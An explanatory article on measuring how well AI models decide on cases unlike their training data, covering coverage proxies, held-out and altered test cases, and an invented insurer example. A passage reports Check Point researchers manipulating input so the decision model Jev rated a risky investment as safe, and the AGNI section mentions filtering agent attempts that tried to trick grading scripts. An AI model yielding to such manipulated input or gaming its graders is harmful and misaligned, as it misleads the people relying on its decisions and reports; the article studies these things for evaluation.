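# Measuring how often an AI model decides well where its training data are thin

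## Decisions, thin training data and the rate to be measured

An AI model's training data contain far more examples of some tasks than of others. Anyone who lets the model make decisions therefore needs to know how often it will choose well on cases unlike those it learned from. They usually can't tell this from an average test score, because when most of the test cases are familiar, a model can average a high score while doing no better than guessing on the rest. Measuring how performance differs between familiar and unfamiliar cases requires a separate procedure, which depends on a few terms that people use loosely in everyday speech.

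A *decision* is the model's choice of one option or action from those available in a described situation. An insurer's model that reads a claim and picks "refuse" from a list of outcomes makes a decision. So does a programming assistant that chooses to run the tests before it changes a file. Writing a summary of the claim is not a decision, even if someone later uses the summary to make one.

A *use case* is a kind of task people use the model for, with its own situations, options and consequences of error. Claims for damaged cars and claims for damaged houses can be two use cases of one model, because the evidence differs and a wrong refusal may leave one customer with a dented door and another without a roof. How broadly to define a use case is partly a judgement. Broad use cases mix familiar and unfamiliar work, while very narrow ones contain only a few cases each. A *slice* is a subset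 of the test cases that share a feature, such as use case, language or date. A slice can include cases from several use cases, as "claims in Polish" or "claims from the past month" would.

Training data are *thin* for a use case when few or none of the training examples resemble its cases. Thinness is a matter of degree, and no agreed number of examples separates thin from plentiful. It also depends on the model, since a use case with thin data for one model may be well covered for another whose developers had access to the insurer's old files.

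### What a rate needs

The *good-decision rate* is the share of cases in a stated population on which the model's decision meets a stated standard. Write x for a case, d(x) for the model's decision on it, and g for a function that equals 1 when the decision meets the standard and 0 when it does not. For a population of N cases,

good-decision rate = (1/N) × Σ g(x, d(x)),

where the sum runs over every case in the population. Testers can rarely run the model on the whole population, part of which usually lies in the future. They take a sample instead, and use the same average over the sample as an estimate.

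The population of cases, the standard for judging decisions and the sampling can each change the measured rate even if the model stays the same. An insurer may be interested in every claim it will receive next year, every claim above a certain sum, or only the claims that its staff found awkward enough to discuss, and the same model will probably have a different rate on each. "The model is right 90% of the time" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the population. The standard matters as much. Decisions can be judged against an expert's choice or the eventual outcome, and the two can differ. For example, a payment that any competent claims handler would have approved may turn out to have gone to a fraudster.

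Sampling is perhaps the easiest part to get wrong without noticing. Closed files with complete paperwork are convenient to collect, but a test made up only of them leaves out disputed and half-documented claims. A random sample avoids that bias but includes few rare cases. If one claim in a hundred is of some unusual kind, a random sample of 500 will contain about five of them. Testers can deliberately draw extra cases of that kind, but they then have to weight each kind by its real share of claims before they quote an overall figure.

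Many models include an element of chance and may decide the same case differently on a second run. The rate for such a model is an average over runs as well as cases, and any statement of the rate should say so. It should also describe the model's instructions, the information it receives and the options it can choose from, because the test measures the model together with all of these, and changing the wording of even one option can change the rate.

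### How training data come to be thin

A large language model begins its training by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have improved its predictions. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on what happens to rare material in this process. Web text roughly follows a power law, in which a small fraction of facts appear very often and most appear rarely. Under Zipf's law, the textbook example, the thousandth most common item appears a thousandth as often as the most common one.

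The expected adjustment to the model from a given fact is proportional to how often that fact appears in the training text. Material about rear-end collisions adjusts the model many times in much the same direction, while material about an obscure clause in marine insurance does so only a few times in the whole of training, and later updates from more common material may overwrite the effect. A rare example that the model predicts badly causes a larger correction, but such corrections are infrequent. According to Badhe and colleagues, the smaller data sets that developers use later to make a model helpful and safe also lean heavily towards common material, so the later stages of training do not reliably repair the gap.

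Gaps in training data can be grouped into four overlapping kinds. Some languages and dialects have little written text, some cultures have a small presence online, and some specialised fields produce few public documents. The fourth kind is gaps in time, which include poorly recorded history and everything after the model's training data end. More text from before that date does not help with a rule that came into force after it.

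The survey is about knowledge, but a decision takes more than knowledge. In its legal examples, models can do well on standardised bar exams yet frequently invent material when users ask about local statutes or the procedural rules of lower courts. Models seem to carry over general legal reasoning from common cases to rare ones, but not knowledge of particular rules. A model trained on hardly any relevant examples may therefore still decide an unfamiliar insurance claim well if the claim calls mostly for general reasoning, which is more likely when the prompt contains the policy. It may decide badly if the claim depends on a detail it never learned. Thin data are a good reason to suspect poor decisions, but only a test can confirm that suspicion. Reading the model's answers is a weak substitute for a test, because on rare topics models often produce fluent falsehoods when they should express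 doubt.

### Thin data, hard tasks and shifted data

How common a task is does not determine how hard it is. Insurers hold vast numbers of records of car accidents, but nobody can reliably tell from two short claim forms which of two drivers who blame each other is telling the truth. A claim on a kind of asset that nobody insured before last week may be easy to decide if the policy covers theft in one plain sentence and the owner reports a theft.

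A model may score low on rare cases because its training data are thin or because the cases are difficult, and published figures often don't separate the two explanations. MIMIC-RD, a study that Badhe and colleagues cite, found that open-source models failed to predict about 60% of the rare diseases in its data, even when the prompt contained the relevant signs and symptoms. Rare diseases seldom appear in training data, but many are also difficult for physicians, so the figure alone does not show how much of the failure comes from thin data. ReDial, a benchmark of dialect, separates the two explanations better. Models often failed on reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they solved reliably in standardised English. Difficulty is a poor explanation of that drop, because the underlying tasks were the same and only the language changed, to a form that is scarcer in training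 text. Both results apply to the models tested, and a newer model needs its own measurement.

Thin data also differ from distribution shift, the machine-learning term for any difference between the mix of cases in training and the mix the model is later used on. Data are thin when few training examples are relevant to a particular kind of case, which can happen with or without a shift. If an insurer's business moves from half cars and half houses to nine-tenths cars, the mix has shifted, but the data are not thin if the model was trained on plenty of both. Conversely, a random test sample from the same source as the training data involves no shift, but the rare cases in it were just as rare in training.

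After a rule changes, thousands of old insurance claims may look exactly like a new one, with the same dents and the same forms, even though the right decision is now the opposite. An old claim should therefore count as resembling the new one only if it matches in whatever determines the right decision, and by that measure the training data contain no examples. The old claims may even make the model's decisions worse, because it learns from them the answer that used to be right.

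### Agents and decision models

In a *language-model agent*, a language model carries out a task step by step. It chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending a message, receives the result, and chooses again. One task can involve dozens of small decisions about which tool to call, whether to retry a failed step, or when to ask a person. Anyone measuring how often an agent decides well has to say whether a case is one step or a whole task, because the two rates can differ widely. If an agent decides each step well 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through ten steps without a bad decision only about 60% of the time.

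A *decision model* returns a probability for each option it receives and writes no text. The developer supplies a description of the situation and one or more questions with their permitted answers. In an example from Cloudflare's *Clef-omni adds audio and video input, Clef-flash is now cheaper*, the model receives a report that a shop's checkout is failing for every customer and scores three teams that might handle it. The software can then send the report to the team with the highest probability. Decision models became a product category after the start-up TypeSafe AI launched one named Jev on 15 September 2026. OpenAI announced its Decisions API on 29 September, and Amazon's cloud business AWS and the network company Cloudflare released their own models on 1 October, according to Goldstuck's *Decision engines are the next big hype*. Some vendors call them "System One" models, after the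 psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive judgement.

Software that sorts inputs into categories is much older than decision models. According to Goldstuck, the new feature is that the developer can define the choices when making a request, whereas a traditional classifier can use only the categories it was trained on. An insurer can therefore ask a decision model about a kind of claim that has no counterpart in its training data, and the answer will come back in the same form as any other. Almeida (2026), the founder of TypeSafe, argues in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that a model that does a task correctly 95% of the time cannot automate it without showing when it is in the other 5%. He offers Jev's probabilities as the remedy. Tests are needed to establish whether such probabilities remain trustworthy on unfamiliar cases.

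A valid answer can still be a bad decision. Goldstuck reports that researchers at the security firm Check Point altered the material Jev was to assess and got it to rate a risky investment as safer than it was, in the correct format. The experiment tested manipulation and did not involve thin data. Outsiders also may not be able to safely infer from what is common on the web which cases Jev's training covered well, because its developers trained it exclusively on synthetic data (artificially generated examples), according to The Indian Express' *Meet Jev, the new AI model built to make decisions*.

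### An invented insurer

The following example, including its figures, is invented to illustrate each step of the procedure. An insurer uses a model to decide claims. For each claim, the model receives the file and picks from a short list of possible decisions. The insurer counts the decision as right when it matches the one its own claims experts chose for the same file. It takes 1,000 claims in the order they arrived, so that the mix reflects its business at the time.

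| Kind of claim (invented data) | Cases | Options per case | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 700 | 4 | 644 |
| Household | 200 | 4 | 170 |
| Under a rule one month old | 60 | 2 | 33 |
| On a kind of asset never insured before | 40 | 5 | 6 |
| All claims | 1,000 | | 853 |

The average good-decision rate is 853 out of 1,000, or 85.3%. The table gives the number of options because random picks are right more often with two options than with five.

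The training data are thin for the last two kinds of claim, which together make up 100 of the 1,000 cases. The model's training ended before the new rule took effect, so every similar claim it learned from fell under the old one. Neither the insurer nor the model's developers had any past claims for the new kind of asset. A list of the 1,000 chosen options would not show which cases these are, but the insurer can identify them because it knows when the rule changed and what it has insured before.

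## Finding where the training data are thin

Most gaps in training data are harder to spot than the insurer's two. A general-purpose model may have learned from millions of pages about car accidents and almost none about damaged beehives, and nobody keeps a list of such gaps. Testers therefore have to rank use cases by *coverage*, the amount of training material that resembles the cases in each one. They do this with proxies, measurable quantities that tend to rise and fall with coverage. Which proxy they use depends mainly on whether they can search the training data.

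### Counting in an open corpus

Some developers publish the text they trained their models on. The infini-gram search index covers several of these corpora. It sorts every position in a corpus by the text that follows, so all copies of a phrase are adjacent and a query can count them in a fraction of a second. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses infini-gram on the training corpora of two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, and explains what the counts mean.

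An exact-match count is a lower bound on how often a passage appears in the training data. The index misses a sentence reprinted with a different quotation mark or line break, and for OLMo 2 it also leaves out a short final stage of training on separate material. A malformed query or a server that is down also returns nothing, so the tester needs to check a count of zero, which can be done by running the same type of query on a phrase that the corpus must contain. Long passages rarely match. Counts for passages from books mostly held steady up to forty words, but a paragraph of 140 words typically returned zero.

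Sentences from a new insurance claim are unlikely to appear word for word in a corpus, so for use cases it makes more sense to count terms. Counting how often two terms occur close together seems to be more informative than counting single terms. "Hail" and "solar panel" are both common, but judging a claim for hail damage to solar panels depends on text that connects them. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined how cleanly OLMo models encode relations such as a country and its currency. The quality of the encoding correlated at 0.82 with how often the two terms appeared together, and at 0.66 and 0.59 with how often each term appeared. This result is about the models' internal representations, not their accuracy.

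The link between counts and accuracy goes back to Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They counted numbers in the Pile, an open corpus, and gave arithmetic questions to three models that had learned from it. Their measure was a performance gap,

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

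With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B averaged 88.2% accuracy on addition, with a gap of 16.8 percentage points. On multiplication it averaged 35.9%, with a gap of 77.6 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times. Frequent numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so some of the gap may come from difficulty rather than frequency.

Studies of later open models find the same pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed an OLMo model through six stages of training and found that it was more likely to recall frequent facts correctly than rare ones. This relationship appeared early and strengthened during training. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) examined clinical abbreviations and their meanings. Estimates of how often each pair occurred in the training text had a correlation with accuracy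 of 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model. Raw counts correlated somewhat less strongly.

The same study found that larger models were still fairly accurate on terms with relatively few examples. A count that is too low for a small model may therefore be enough for a larger one. These open models are much smaller than the strongest models of 2026. Counts can help rank use cases, but they don't give a threshold below which coverage is too thin.

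### Retrieving the nearest examples

Counting shared words doesn't show whether any training example called for the same decision, which is what matters. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (Gao, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a method that gets closer to this by comparing a new task for a robot with the demonstrations in the robot's training data. A demonstration consists of camera images, an instruction such as "put the lemon on the plate" and the movements that carried it out.

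RADAR first turns the opening images and instruction of each task into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. In the main experiments, it then retrieves the 20 demonstrations nearest to the new task. The embeddings come from inside a model that controls robots, because such a model should react only to changes that call for different movements. In one test, replacing a knife with a fork in the same position shifted the embedding by 0.021, while moving the knife shifted it by 0.145.

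Next, a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) compares the new task with each of the 20 demonstrations, using a list of possible differences. Visual differences, such as the lighting or the colour of the table, leave the required movement unchanged. Behavioural differences, such as an object's position or shape, require a new movement. A demonstration with no difference of either kind is a match.

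RADAR classifies a task as familiar if at least one demonstration matches it. If none matches but at least one differs only visually, the task requires visual generalisation. Otherwise it requires behavioural generalisation.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on tasks for which they knew the right classification. Over 96% of the retrieved sets contained a demonstration that RADAR needed. The comparisons were less reliable than the retrieval. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made them, RADAR correctly classified 92.5% of trials for picking up and placing objects, 72.8% for unzipping a lunch bag and 55.2% for folding a dress, where the differences are harder to see.

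RADAR wrongly called 64 of 392 new scenarios familiar (46 visually new and 18 behaviourally new), but only 9 of 195 familiar ones new. Gao and colleagues suspect that the one-match rule is the cause, and simple arithmetic supports them. If each comparison has a 1% chance of producing a false match, and the errors are independent, 20 comparisons will produce at least one false match about 18% of the time.

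Requiring two matches raised accuracy on dress folding from 55.2% to 71.0%, but lowered it on picking and placing from 92.5% to 84.7%. This rule would probably do worse on real data, because the experimenters had given every familiar task two matching demonstrations. Another variant left a scenario undecided when its classification depended on a single demonstration. This happened in 12–28% of scenarios, and the variant was more accurate on the rest. It is perhaps the best of the three for ranking use cases, since a person can look at the undecided scenarios.

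Even a correct match shows only that the training data contain at least one suitable example. As discussed in the account of rare material in training, one example among a million may have little effect on the model. So RADAR can find use cases with no coverage, but it can't distinguish thin from plentiful coverage unless the tester also counts the matches.

An insurer with access to the training claims could follow the same steps. It would retrieve the 20 nearest old claims for each new one and ask a claims expert to list every difference that could change the decision. RADAR covers only the start of a task, so it misses differences that emerge later. Comparing claim forms would similarly miss a change in the law that the forms don't mention, so the expert's list would have to include the date of the rule in force.

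### How much detail to compare

Nearly every case is new if the comparison includes enough detail. In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) show how much the level of detail affects the number of cases that count as new. They studied agents that help simulated customers with faulty phones, and reduced each moment of a conversation to a *decision state*, a few facts about the case: the kind of problem, whether it was fixed, whether anything prevented a fix, and which check came next in a set order. They then counted how often new conversations reached a state absent from 1,721 earlier ones.

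Only 2 of 965 test conversations (0.2%) did so. When Vatsa and Eiers instead compared the full record of which checks the agent had made, 518 (54%) reached a record that the earlier conversations lacked. The share of conversations with something new in them thus depended on the description used.

The coarse description seems to have kept most of what the decisions needed, since a controller that acted on a few such facts, with no language model, solved 90 of 114 tasks in one test. But the earlier conversations were logs that Vatsa and Eiers used to build their controller, not the language model's training data. The count therefore shows how often an agent's situations recur and doesn't measure what the model learned. Language models also played the customers, who may vary less than real ones.

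An insurer's description of a claim should therefore include only the facts that determine the right decision. If it also includes the customer's street, even common kinds of claims will look new.

### Proxies for a closed model

Most commercial developers don't publish their training data, which leaves outsiders with indirect evidence.

The simplest proxy for thin data is the date on which the training data end. Badhe and colleagues report that models often answer questions about later events with outdated information. This proxy misses topics that existed before the cut-off but are still rare in the data.

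Rarity on the web is a broader proxy for thin training data. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 tasks in common and rare versions that were equally complex. GPT-4 scored 42% on translation into the most common form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% on a rare form. They also tested it on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in web text than a shift of 12, because some online communities use it.

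The shift cipher also helps to separate rarity from difficulty. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy found that GPT-4's accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, but jumped at a shift of 13. If a solver can count in either direction, 13 takes more steps than any other shift, so the jump can be explained by how often that shift appears in training data, but not by difficulty.

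These results are from models that are now old. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Its scores on common and rare versions were similar, but many were close to 100%, which leaves little room for a gap. When the tasks were made harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with the same letter, it again did better on the common version. Even when its scores on the two versions were about the same, it sometimes used more tokens on the rare one. On acronyms, for example, it scored 100% and 99.9% but used far more tokens on the rare version. Newer models may have narrowed the gap further, but an easy test would not show whether they had closed it.

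Testers can't reliably estimate how rare a task is on the web from how common it is at work. *Diagnosing our datasets* compared how often abbreviations appear in a web-based training corpus and in real hospital notes, and found a correlation of only 0.15. An abbreviation that doctors write every day may hardly ever appear in the model's training data.

Text probability is another option. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the average over a text of T tokens,

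(1/T) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens),

is higher for text that resembles what the model learned from. If a provider doesn't disclose these probabilities, an open model can stand in, on the assumption that both learned from similar web text. In McCoy and colleagues' earlier tests, GPT-4 decoded ciphers correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. The corresponding range for o1-preview was 92% to 47%.

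Those figures concern the probability of the *answer*. When a model chooses from a fixed list of options, most of the text is in the input. McCoy and colleagues found that the input's probability mattered less than the answer's. GPT-4 scored 21% when encoding probable sentences and 11% when encoding improbable ones. Spelling mistakes and form codes also make a text improbable without making the decision less familiar.

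### Distance inside the model

Testers who can inspect a model's internals can measure how far its internal representation of a new input lies from those of familiar inputs. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) studied an image classifier that sorted radar images into ten classes. They trained 50 instances of one architecture, each starting from different random values, on synthetic images with random noise added.

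For each image, the testers took the output of the classifier's last hidden layer and measured its distance to the nearest image in a reference set drawn from the same kind of noisy synthetic data. They set a threshold that only 1% of the reference images exceeded and flagged any test image beyond it as an outlier. The figures below are for four of the instances. Each test set contained 1,345 images, and the synthetic ones had no added noise.

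| Instance | Synthetic images flagged | Accuracy, flagged / not flagged | Real images flagged | Accuracy, flagged / not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.2% | 98.2% / 98.9% | 30.2% | 52.2% / 76.3% |
| B | 92.0% | 91.7% / 83.2% | 30.3% | 68.6% / 84.7% |
| C | 48.3% | 98.3% / 99.9% | 15.8% | 72.3% / 82.8% |
| D | 90.6% | 93.2% / 96.1% | 32.1% | 77.8% / 91.7% |

The four instances flagged between 48.3% and 92.0% of the same synthetic images. All four had learned from the same underlying images, so their coverage was essentially the same, and most of that range must come from something other than coverage. The flags were also poor predictors of accuracy on these images. Instance B was more accurate on the ones it flagged than on the ones it didn't.

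The flags were more useful on real radar images, where accuracy was 10 to 24 points lower on flagged images than on the others. But every instance flagged a smaller share of the real images than of the synthetic ones, even though it was less accurate on the real ones. A tester who used the share of flagged images to predict which set had lower accuracy would have picked the wrong set. Across all 50 instances, the share of images *not* flagged correlated significantly with accuracy only for this set of real images, and the correlation was weak (0.36). Rainey and colleagues conclude that their method can't replace measuring performance.

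This result comes from one small image classifier, and distances inside a large language model may behave differently. The method also needs a reference set from the training data. An outsider without access to that data would have to substitute material the model has probably learned from, which adds another guess.

### Why every proxy can fail

All of these proxies depend on how a case is described, and the description can be unusual even when the underlying problem is common. An insurance claim for a hot-air balloon soaked by a leaking garage roof contains a rare pair of terms, but may need only the ordinary clause on water damage. Razeghi and colleagues found a similar exception in their arithmetic tests. GPT-J-6B converted decades to years almost perfectly for both frequent and less frequent numbers, probably because the task only requires adding a zero at the end.

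The opposite error, mistaking thin data for plentiful data, is more dangerous. When McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4, it correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31. The two requests look almost identical, but the first converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and the second has no particular use. Claims under the insurer's new rule also look like older ones, so text probability and word counts would both make the training data seem plentiful.

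### A procedure for ranking use cases

Each proxy misses different cases, so a tester should use at least two that rely on different evidence. Web counts and text probability are a poor pair because both depend on wording and tend to fail on the same cases. A better pair is one of them and a check on whatever determines the right decision.

The invented insurer could draw 20 files at random from each kind of claim. For each file, a claims expert writes down the facts and the rule that settle it, and looks for a precedent, meaning a comparable claim decided before the model's training cut-off. A colleague counts how often the file's two most important terms appear close together in an open web corpus. The insurer treats a precedent in 15 or more of the 20 files as high and in fewer than 5 as low. For the median count of the paired terms, it uses 10,000 and 100 as the limits. These limits are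 arbitrary, and others would also be reasonable.

| Kind of claim (invented data) | Files with a precedent, of 20 | Median count of term pairs | Coverage band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20 | 40,000 | Plentiful |
| Household | 18 | 2,500 | Moderate |
| Under a rule one month old | 0 | 35,000 | Thin |
| On a kind of asset never insured before | 0 | 4 | Thin |

Each kind of claim goes into the band that matches its lower reading. This will put some well-covered kinds of claim in the thin band and lead to some unnecessary testing. Using the higher reading would have put claims under the new rule in the plentiful band with ordinary car claims, and that band's average would have hidden their errors.

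The insurer should write down the limits and the bands before anyone sees the model's scores. Otherwise, it will be tempted to move a use case with a poor score into the thin band, and thin data will then seem to explain every failure.

The insurer should also record disagreements between the proxies, such as the 0 and the 35,000 for the new rule. The scores may later suggest which proxy was the better guide for that kind of claim. The insurer can use that to set the bands for its next test, but it should not change the current ones.

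## Building test cases the model has not learned

The insurer now knows which kinds of claim to worry about, but its sample contains only 60 claims under the new rule and 40 on the new kind of asset. The insurer needs more of both, and the model must not have learned their answers. Testers can keep a whole domain out of training, collect cases that arose after training, ask experts to write new ones, or alter familiar tasks so that the usual solution no longer works.

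### Holding out a domain

Developers usually test a model on a random part of the data they collected. A high score shows only that the model can handle more cases from the same source. In a *domain hold-out*, they remove a whole domain or source, such as every household claim or every file from one branch office, train the model on the rest, and test it on what they removed. The score shows how well the model applies what it learned to a domain or source it had no examples from.

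Only someone who controls the training can do this. The insurer could hold out household claims when it fine-tunes a model (continues its training on a smaller set of examples), but the general-purpose model it starts from has probably already been trained on text about burst pipes. The result would show the effect of leaving household claims out of the fine-tuning, which is a weaker test than leaving them out of all training.

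A held-out domain may also resemble the remaining data more closely than a truly new one would. For example, two branches of one insurer share forms and policies. Results from one domain may not hold for others, since a model that decides well about houses may decide badly about boats. Holding out each domain in turn gives a more reliable estimate, but it requires training the model several times. This is worthwhile because a random validation set can be badly misleading, as with a fine-tuned decision model that was less accurate outside its own validation set.

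### Collecting cases from after training

A model can't have learned from an insurance claim that didn't exist when its training ended. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, applies this idea by continually releasing new problems (Sharma and Chopra, 2026, *EsoLang-Bench*). The method suits claims under the insurer's new rule.

A recent case can still be familiar. A rear-end collision from last week is much like many earlier ones, so a test made up of recent claims of all kinds would mostly measure performance on familiar cases. The tester should select cases by both date and coverage band.

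Early samples are also unrepresentative. Simple claims close first, so few of the claims with a known outcome a month after a rule change will involve disputes. A model's stated cut-off date may not cover later stages of its training, and a model with a search tool can look up what happened afterwards. Finally, the test set goes out of date, because next year's model may have trained on this year's cases.

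### Asking experts to write cases

Experts can write cases for situations that have hardly occurred yet. DeepSWE, a programming test described in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, consists of problems that people wrote for real software projects without taking them from existing or solved code. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of them, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 5%.

A newly worded task may still pose a familiar problem. One DeepSWE task is to add a feature to the programming language ABS that lets users select, for example, every third item in a list. Python has long had the same feature with the same notation, so a model may be able to apply a design it already knows to the new project. That is a useful skill, but a tester who wants to measure how a model performs without relevant training examples would have to look for such precedents first.

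Experts also tend to write cases that interest them. An insurer's staff, asked to write claims on a new kind of asset, may write about ingenious frauds even though most customers will report an ordinary theft. One remedy is to give each writer the facts of a randomly chosen customer and policy and ask for the most likely claim. A second expert should then decide the case without seeing the intended answer, since disagreement between the two experts may mean that the case is ambiguous.

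### Altering a familiar task

A *base-novel pair* consists of a task that the model usually does well and a copy in which one changed condition makes the usual solution fail. Everything else stays the same, so a drop in score from the base version to the novel one is more informative than a low score on unrelated new cases.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting*, gave language models 11 such tasks, which they called counterfactual. They treated the answer to a task as depending on both the input and a "world", the set of conditions that apply. In arithmetic, the default world is base 10, where 15 + 16 = 31. In base 9, 15 + 16 = 32. Another task used a version of Python that numbers list positions from one instead of zero, and another used chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. Games with changed rules work the same way, and can also be used to compare a model's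 beliefs with its choices.

A model might fail simply because it overlooked the changed condition. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer depends on the condition. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the altered tasks than on the original ones. Models scored above chance on most altered tasks, so some of their skill carried over, but in some cases their accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

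Performance also fell less when the alteration was a common one. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Giving the models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic but did not close it. These models are now outdated, but later tests use much the same design.

### AGNI and its base-novel pairs

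Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, automatically built pairs of tasks for agents that type commands into a computer terminal. In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, which agents usually do with the nohup command. In the altered version, nohup fails to launch the server, although starting it directly still works. The instruction and grading scripts stay the same, and the agent receives no warning.

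The system, AGNI, uses GPT-5.5 in every role that calls for a language model. It builds a pair as follows:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if no attempt passes the grading scripts.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them, for example that a certain folder is writable. It then proposes changes that break an assumption. A change can affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it may do or how the system responds.
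3. AGNI discards duplicates and implausible proposals. For each remaining one, GPT-5.5 builds the altered environment and writes an adapted solution. The adapted solution must pass, and the original solution must fail.
4. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times and must succeed at least once. It also reviews the attempts. AGNI rejects the pair if any successful attempt did not involve adapting to the change, or if any attempt tried to trick the grading scripts.

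The final test sets contain 140 pairs based on the Endless Terminals collection, 118 on TB-Lite and 87 on Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models attempted each task five times. The table shows the gap in percentage points, with the percentages of successful attempts on the base and novel versions in brackets. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.1 points from the difference between the two percentages.

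| Model | Endless Terminals (140 pairs) | TB-Lite (118 pairs) | Terminal-Bench 2 (87 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.5 (97.0 → 74.5) | 21.5 (93.2 → 71.7) | 9.1 (88.8 → 79.7) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6 (94.5 → 61.9) | 25.5 (65.0 → 39.5) | 29.3 (75.9 → 46.6) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.0 (92.7 → 74.7) | 25.3 (83.6 → 58.3) | 12.4 (73.8 → 61.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 (89.4 → 74.2) | 20.8 (70.2 → 49.3) | 12.0 (66.0 → 54.0) |
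| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2 (78.6 → 29.4) | 35.1 (52.7 → 17.6) | 14.7 (28.0 → 13.3) |
| Grok-4.20 | 36.4 (71.9 → 35.5) | 31.7 (48.3 → 16.6) | 23.4 (40.0 → 16.6) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.9 (64.5 → 23.6) | 22.1 (32.4 → 10.3) | 14.3 (21.1 → 6.9) |
| Average | 30.7 (84.1 → 53.4) | 26.0 (63.6 → 37.6) | 16.5 (56.2 → 39.8) |

Every model did worse on the novel tasks in all three sets, but the scores of models that did better on the base tasks did not always fall less. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored 5 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the base tasks but 12 points lower on the novel ones.

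The gap alone can mislead too, because a low base score cannot fall far. On TB-Lite, Mistral-Large-3 and GPT-5.5 have almost the same gap, but Mistral-Large-3 lost 68% of its base score and GPT-5.5 lost 23%. Reports should therefore give both scores alongside the gap.

GPT-5.5's results need some caution. The filter removed altered tasks that GPT-5.5 failed in all eight attempts, which probably favours it, but the changes targeted assumptions it had made, which may disadvantage it. The changes were still relevant to the other models, whose attempts encountered the altered component 90.7–99.0% of the time.

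It is less clear how much AGNI reveals about thin training data. In one altered task, the agent has to count error messages in log files stored in UTF-16, an old, well-documented text encoding. A model's training data probably include plenty about UTF-16, which is just unexpected in those files. AGNI measures how well agents recover when a normal assumption fails. An agent could recover well and still decide badly about an asset that hardly any text covers.

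### Checking that both versions are equally hard

Pairing separates unfamiliarity from difficulty only if the altered task is inherently as hard as the original. If the altered task takes more steps, even a solver equally familiar with both versions will do worse on it.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always make the altered task as hard as the original. Base 11 has one more digit to reason about than base 10, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. A musician recalling a melody in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. There may not even be an objective measure of difficulty.

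A test case can also be more familiar to the model than the tester intended. The altered version may have appeared in the training data, or the model may convert it back to the familiar one. For example, if a tester makes a logic puzzle about dogs absurd by replacing "dogs" with "headphones", the model can change the word back and solve the original.

AGNI's checks show that someone can solve the altered task, not that it is equally hard. An agent that encounters the blocked nohup command has to notice the failure, find the cause and choose another method, none of which the base task requires. Singh and colleagues examined part of this extra burden by telling agents about the change in advance, without saying how to deal with it. They calculated

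recovered share = (score when told − novel score) / (base score − novel score).

On Endless Terminals, agents that knew what had changed recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across the models. The rest of the gap came from the difficulty of acting on that knowledge. Neither part measures unfamiliarity alone, because a familiar change can also be hard to detect.

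A better check uses solvers who are equally familiar with both versions. For arithmetic, a simple program can count the steps each version needs. For decisions that call for judgement, testers can give experts the changed condition in writing, make sure nobody sees both versions of the same case, and compare accuracy and time between the versions.

Suppose the insurer takes 40 ordinary car claims and changes one policy clause in each so that the right decision changes. Its experts decide 39 of the originals and 37 of the altered claims correctly, a fall of 5 percentage points. The model gets 37 and 25 right, a fall of 30 points. Subtracting the experts' fall leaves about 25 points that extra difficulty doesn't seem to explain. This adjustment is rough because the experts are used to the old clause too. Some of their errors may come from habit, and subtracting those would understate the effect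 of unfamiliarity.

### The same problems in rare programming languages

A tester can build another kind of pair by setting the same programming problem in a common language and a rare one. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to classical algorithms. Models had to solve them in five "esoteric" languages, which programmers invented mostly as curiosities. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and programs in another, Shakespeare, read like plays. A solution counted only if it passed all six tests for its problem.

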